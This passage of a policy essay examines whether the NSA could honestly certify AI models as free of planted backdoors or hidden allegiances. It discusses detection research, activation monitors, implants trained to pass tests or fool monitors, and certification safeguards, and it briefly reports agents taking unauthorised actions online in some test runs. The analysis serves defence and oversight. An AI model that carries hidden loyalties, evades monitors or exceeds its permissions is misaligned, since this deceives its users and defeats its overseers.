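In one TrojAI round, four teams' detectors separated poisoned language models from clean ones perfectly. But when the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and the triggers can be abstract ideas instead of fixed phrases. Some implants can escape every known test, so a clean result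 never proves that a model has no implant.

Users could also watch for the moment an implant takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple monitor of a model's internal activity detected almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, in some cases without information about the trigger. A monitor would keep working after installation, when a certificate can no longer help. But researchers built those models for the experiments, and Lamerton and Roger point out that nobody knows whether the method works on a model trained to deceive the monitor.

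### What the NSA could add

The NSA's greatest advantage would be its knowledge of whom to suspect. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, detection had some success only with the beneficiary's name, which a spy agency is one of the few organisations that might obtain. If the NSA intercepted messages in which a foreign service discussed a model it had tampered with, the agency's examiners could start with questions about that service, whereas a university laboratory would have to guess whom to ask about.

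This advantage applies mainly to foreign beneficiaries. American law restricts the NSA's spying on Americans, so the agency would normally have much less information about a chief executive in California who had trained a model to serve him. It would also have to guard against false alarms, since leading questions based on a mistaken tip could make a model appear to have a hidden allegiance when it has none.

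The agency's skill is harder to judge. On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the NSA promises a "hacker mindset" and deep technical expertise, but there is no public evidence of how well its staff find hidden loyalties. Reese and colleagues found that even specialists had to do a lot of new work to move a detection method from one kind of AI to another. Expertise in ciphers may therefore help less than expected, although the NSA could hire the necessary people or learn from TrojAI, in which NIST did much of the testing.

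The NSA also needs trustworthy models for its own use. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June memorandum directs the national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to ensure that their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, wants to be ready even for staff who ask for a Chinese-made model. Anyone who plans to run such a model on a military network has a strong reason to search it thoroughly.

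That gives the agency a strong incentive to test honestly, but a weaker incentive to publish the result. It could reject a model for National Security Systems and tell nobody else, just as it could protect military routers from a flaw and leave hospitals exposed. Its own purchases might be better evidence than its certificates. If the NSA ran exactly the same weights for its most secret work, it would be trusting them with its own secrets, as it does with the encryption method ML-KEM. But this would not be evidence against a hidden allegiance to the American government, because such an allegiance would not endanger the NSA's secrets.

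### Where its interests could bend the verdict

Suppose the NSA discovers that a popular Chinese model gives weak security advice whenever the user seems to work for a foreign ministry, and that China's spies planted this behaviour to make those ministries easier to hack. The NSA could exploit the same weaknesses, or watch which ministries the spies were targeting. A public warning would end both opportunities, so the NSA would face the same equities problem as it does with a flaw in a router.

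But the agency's interests could also lead it to accuse a model unfairly. The administration wants the world to choose American AI over Chinese AI, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models helped businesses avoid them, as Senator Budd's office pointed out. An NSA verdict against a Chinese model would serve that policy whether or not the evidence was good. If the agency kept its evidence secret, users could not tell whether the verdict was a real finding or propaganda.

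The NSA would face the opposite temptation with an American model that foreigners use. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that the government wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). If foreign ministries and arms companies adopted such a model, a hidden allegiance to the United States would be very valuable to the NSA. Even if nobody in the government had planted it, exposing it would embarrass an American company and hurt exports. Yet the government's testing programme leaves out open-weight models, the kind Cairncross was promoting.

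The NSA would find it hardest to report an allegiance that the American government had asked for, because it would have to expose its own operation or a sister agency's. There is no evidence of such an allegiance, but the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG makes the possibility reasonable to consider. If the model secretly served the president personally, the NSA's director would have to report it knowing that the president could dismiss him, as President Trump dismissed General Haugh in 2025.

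A developer might also find it hard to refuse such a request. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) notes that the June memorandum directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. The clause may not have been written with hidden allegiances in mind, but a company that refused a secret request could worry about losing its contracts.

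Finally, the NSA depends on developers to volunteer their models for early testing. A company whose model failed might not offer the next one. Access can also end suddenly, as it did when the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One.

Buying from several suppliers makes the agency less dependent on any one of them. The agency can also test a released model without the developer's permission, and Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of its model's hacking ability. But if the agency tested a closed model only through its public service, it would not see the weights or the training data.

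### How much a certificate lowers the risk

An example shows how much depends on what the NSA does with its findings. The figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose 10,000 models are submitted for certification and 2 percent of them, or 200, carry an implant. Suppose also that the NSA's tests catch 60 percent of the implants, or 120, and never flag a clean model.

| What the NSA does with the 120 it finds | Models with an implant that it certifies | All models it certifies | Risk in a certified model |
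|---|---|---|---|
| Reports all of them | 80 | 9,880 | 0.81% |
| Certifies half of them as clean | 140 | 9,940 | 1.41% |
| Certifies all of them as clean | 200 | 10,000 | 2.00% |

An honest certificate cuts the risk by more than half, from 2 percent to 0.81 percent. If the NSA conceals half of the hidden allegiances it finds, about half of that reduction is lost. If it conceals all of them, a certified model is as risky as any other, and users who trust the certificate and stop doing their own checks are worse off than before.

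Users could not tell from the failure rate whether the agency was concealing anything. An honest examiner whose tests caught only 30 percent of implants would also certify 140 of the 200 models that had them, leaving the same 1.41 percent risk. In both cases the public would see 60 models fail and 9,940 pass.

The risk also differs between users, which the average doesn't show. Suppose 20 of the 200 implants serve American intelligence and the NSA never reports those, but is honest about the other 180. It then reports 108 implants, and the overall risk is 0.93 percent, not much worse than with complete honesty. An American hospital could reasonably be satisfied with that. A foreign ministry worried about American spying would learn nothing useful, because all 20 of the implants it feared would have passed.

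If the NSA found a useful implant, it could leave the application pending instead of issuing a false certificate, and outsiders would see only a slow review. The certificates it did issue would remain accurate, but people already using the affected model would get no warning. A deadline for every verdict would prevent this, but it would force an agency that wanted to protect its source to choose between exposing the implant and lying.

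The example optimistically assumes no false alarms. If the tests wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean models, 490 of them would fail alongside the 120 real cases, so four out of five flagged models would be clean. The examiner would have to investigate each flagged model and dismiss most of them. A dishonest examiner could then hide a real implant among the dismissals by calling it a natural trojan.

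### A second examiner and published methods

A second examiner would help even if the NSA were completely honest. Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team. In the example, suppose a second examiner also catches 60 percent of implants, and its misses are unrelated to the NSA's. Only 32 of the 200 implants would get past both, lowering the risk to 0.33 percent. If the NSA reported nothing, the second examiner alone would still keep the risk at 0.81 percent. The NSA would also have to consider that someone else might announce an implant it concealed.

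These benefits depend on the examiner's independence. If both examiners used the same tests, they would miss the same implants and the risk would stay at 0.81 percent. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggested as assessors, has relevant experience because its staff helped evaluate detectors for TrojAI. But the Defense Department funds the institute, so it would be poorly placed to expose an allegiance that the department wanted.

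A foreign examiner would be freer to do that. Britain's AI Security Institute has published unwelcome findings about American products. In August it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, Nextgov reported. But Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, so a suspicious third country would probably want its own examiner. Developers may be reluctant to give their weights to several governments, because each copy adds to the risk of theft.

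Publishing the methods would also show users what the examiners had checked. The experts who reviewed Clipper's cipher did not assess the escrow system, and a certificate for an AI model could leave out just as much. Users would need to know whether the examiners saw the weights and training data, which beneficiaries they considered, and how many implants their tests caught in trials. An examiner that had looked only for fixed triggers could not then claim to have ruled out a broad allegiance.

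However, full publication would help people who plant implants, because they could train a model until it passed. Khilar's rule failed against models trained this way. TrojAI found a workable compromise by publishing many of its datasets and a leaderboard while hiding the models used in the final tests. The NSA could likewise describe its methods and their success rates but keep the exact questions secret.

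An outside body could also test the NSA with a method from TrojAI, in which NIST built models with known implants and kept the test set hidden from the research teams. It could slip similar models in among the NSA's normal applications and count how many the agency reported. If the agency could not tell these decoys from real cases, the count would measure its honesty as well as its skill. But the NSA might well recognize the decoys, since no foreign spies would be discussing them and no large company would be behind them. It could then report every decoy and still conceal the implants it valued.

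### Tying a certificate to the exact weights

Developers update their models often, and a certificate for last month's version is weak evidence about this month's. Somebody could also alter a model after the examination, as intruders did with Juniper's software. An examiner can publish a checksum of the weights it tested, so that anyone who downloads the model can confirm that its weights match.

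This works well for models that people run on their own computers. Most people use the leading models through a company's online service, where they cannot see the weights and have to trust the company to run the certified ones. An inspector with access to the company's computers could check from time to time that it does, and specialised hardware might eventually check automatically.

Even if the weights match, the model may behave differently. A company can change how a model acts by giving it hidden instructions at the start of each conversation, or by controlling which documents it can search. Instructions to favour the company's owner would leave the checksum unchanged. A useful certificate would also have to cover the instructions and search tools, and expire when they changed.

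If a certificate applied only to exact weights, every retrained version would need a new examination. Thousands of businesses adapt open-weight models, and no agency could examine all the results. The checksum would at least show that these versions had no certificate.

### A duty to disclose, and inspection by Congress

The most direct remedy for concealment would be a law requiring the NSA to disclose every implant it finds, with no exception for intelligence value. The rule for implants in certified models should be stricter than the one the Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies to software flaws, because the certificate is the government's assurance to users that the model has no implant. If the NSA obeyed the law, the risk in the example would fall from 1.41 percent back to 0.81 percent.

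The law would have to override the clause in the 2026 memorandum on National Security Systems that protects intelligence activities. Breaking Defense notes that developers may or may not learn the results of the NSA's hacking assessments. But telling the developer would not be enough, because if it planted the allegiance, a private warning would only help it hide the evidence. Users would also need to know, perhaps after a short fixed delay to arrange a replacement.

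Such a law could make the agency less willing to look for implants. A codebreaker who found a useful implant in a Chinese model would have to give it up, so managers might keep the certification staff away from foreign models or avoid recording suspicions as findings. The law could reduce this problem by covering implants found by any part of the NSA, not just by its examiners. But the agency would then lose some intelligence, and Congress would have to decide that honest certificates were worth the loss. A narrower version would apply only to models that the NSA had certified or was examining.

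Nobody outside the NSA could see whether it was complying with a disclosure law, so the law would need inspectors. The congressional intelligence committees, which can read classified records, could require a list of every model the agency had examined, with the result and the reason for any delay, and compare it with the published verdicts. Their staff could also interview examiners in private. These checks might uncover suppressed findings that no public safeguard would detect, including an allegiance that the executive branch had requested.

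Congress has its own reasons to want a strong NSA. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). That view is defensible, but a committee that holds it may sympathise with officials who want to keep a useful implant. If the evidence stayed classified, as the Senate's full study of DES did, members who disagreed could be unable to tell the public why.

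Inspectors also depend on the agency's records, and the NSA has said it cannot find its own report on Dual_EC_DRBG. Congress could make such a loss less likely by requiring the NSA to file each test result with an outside inspector on the day it is produced, before anyone has judged its importance.
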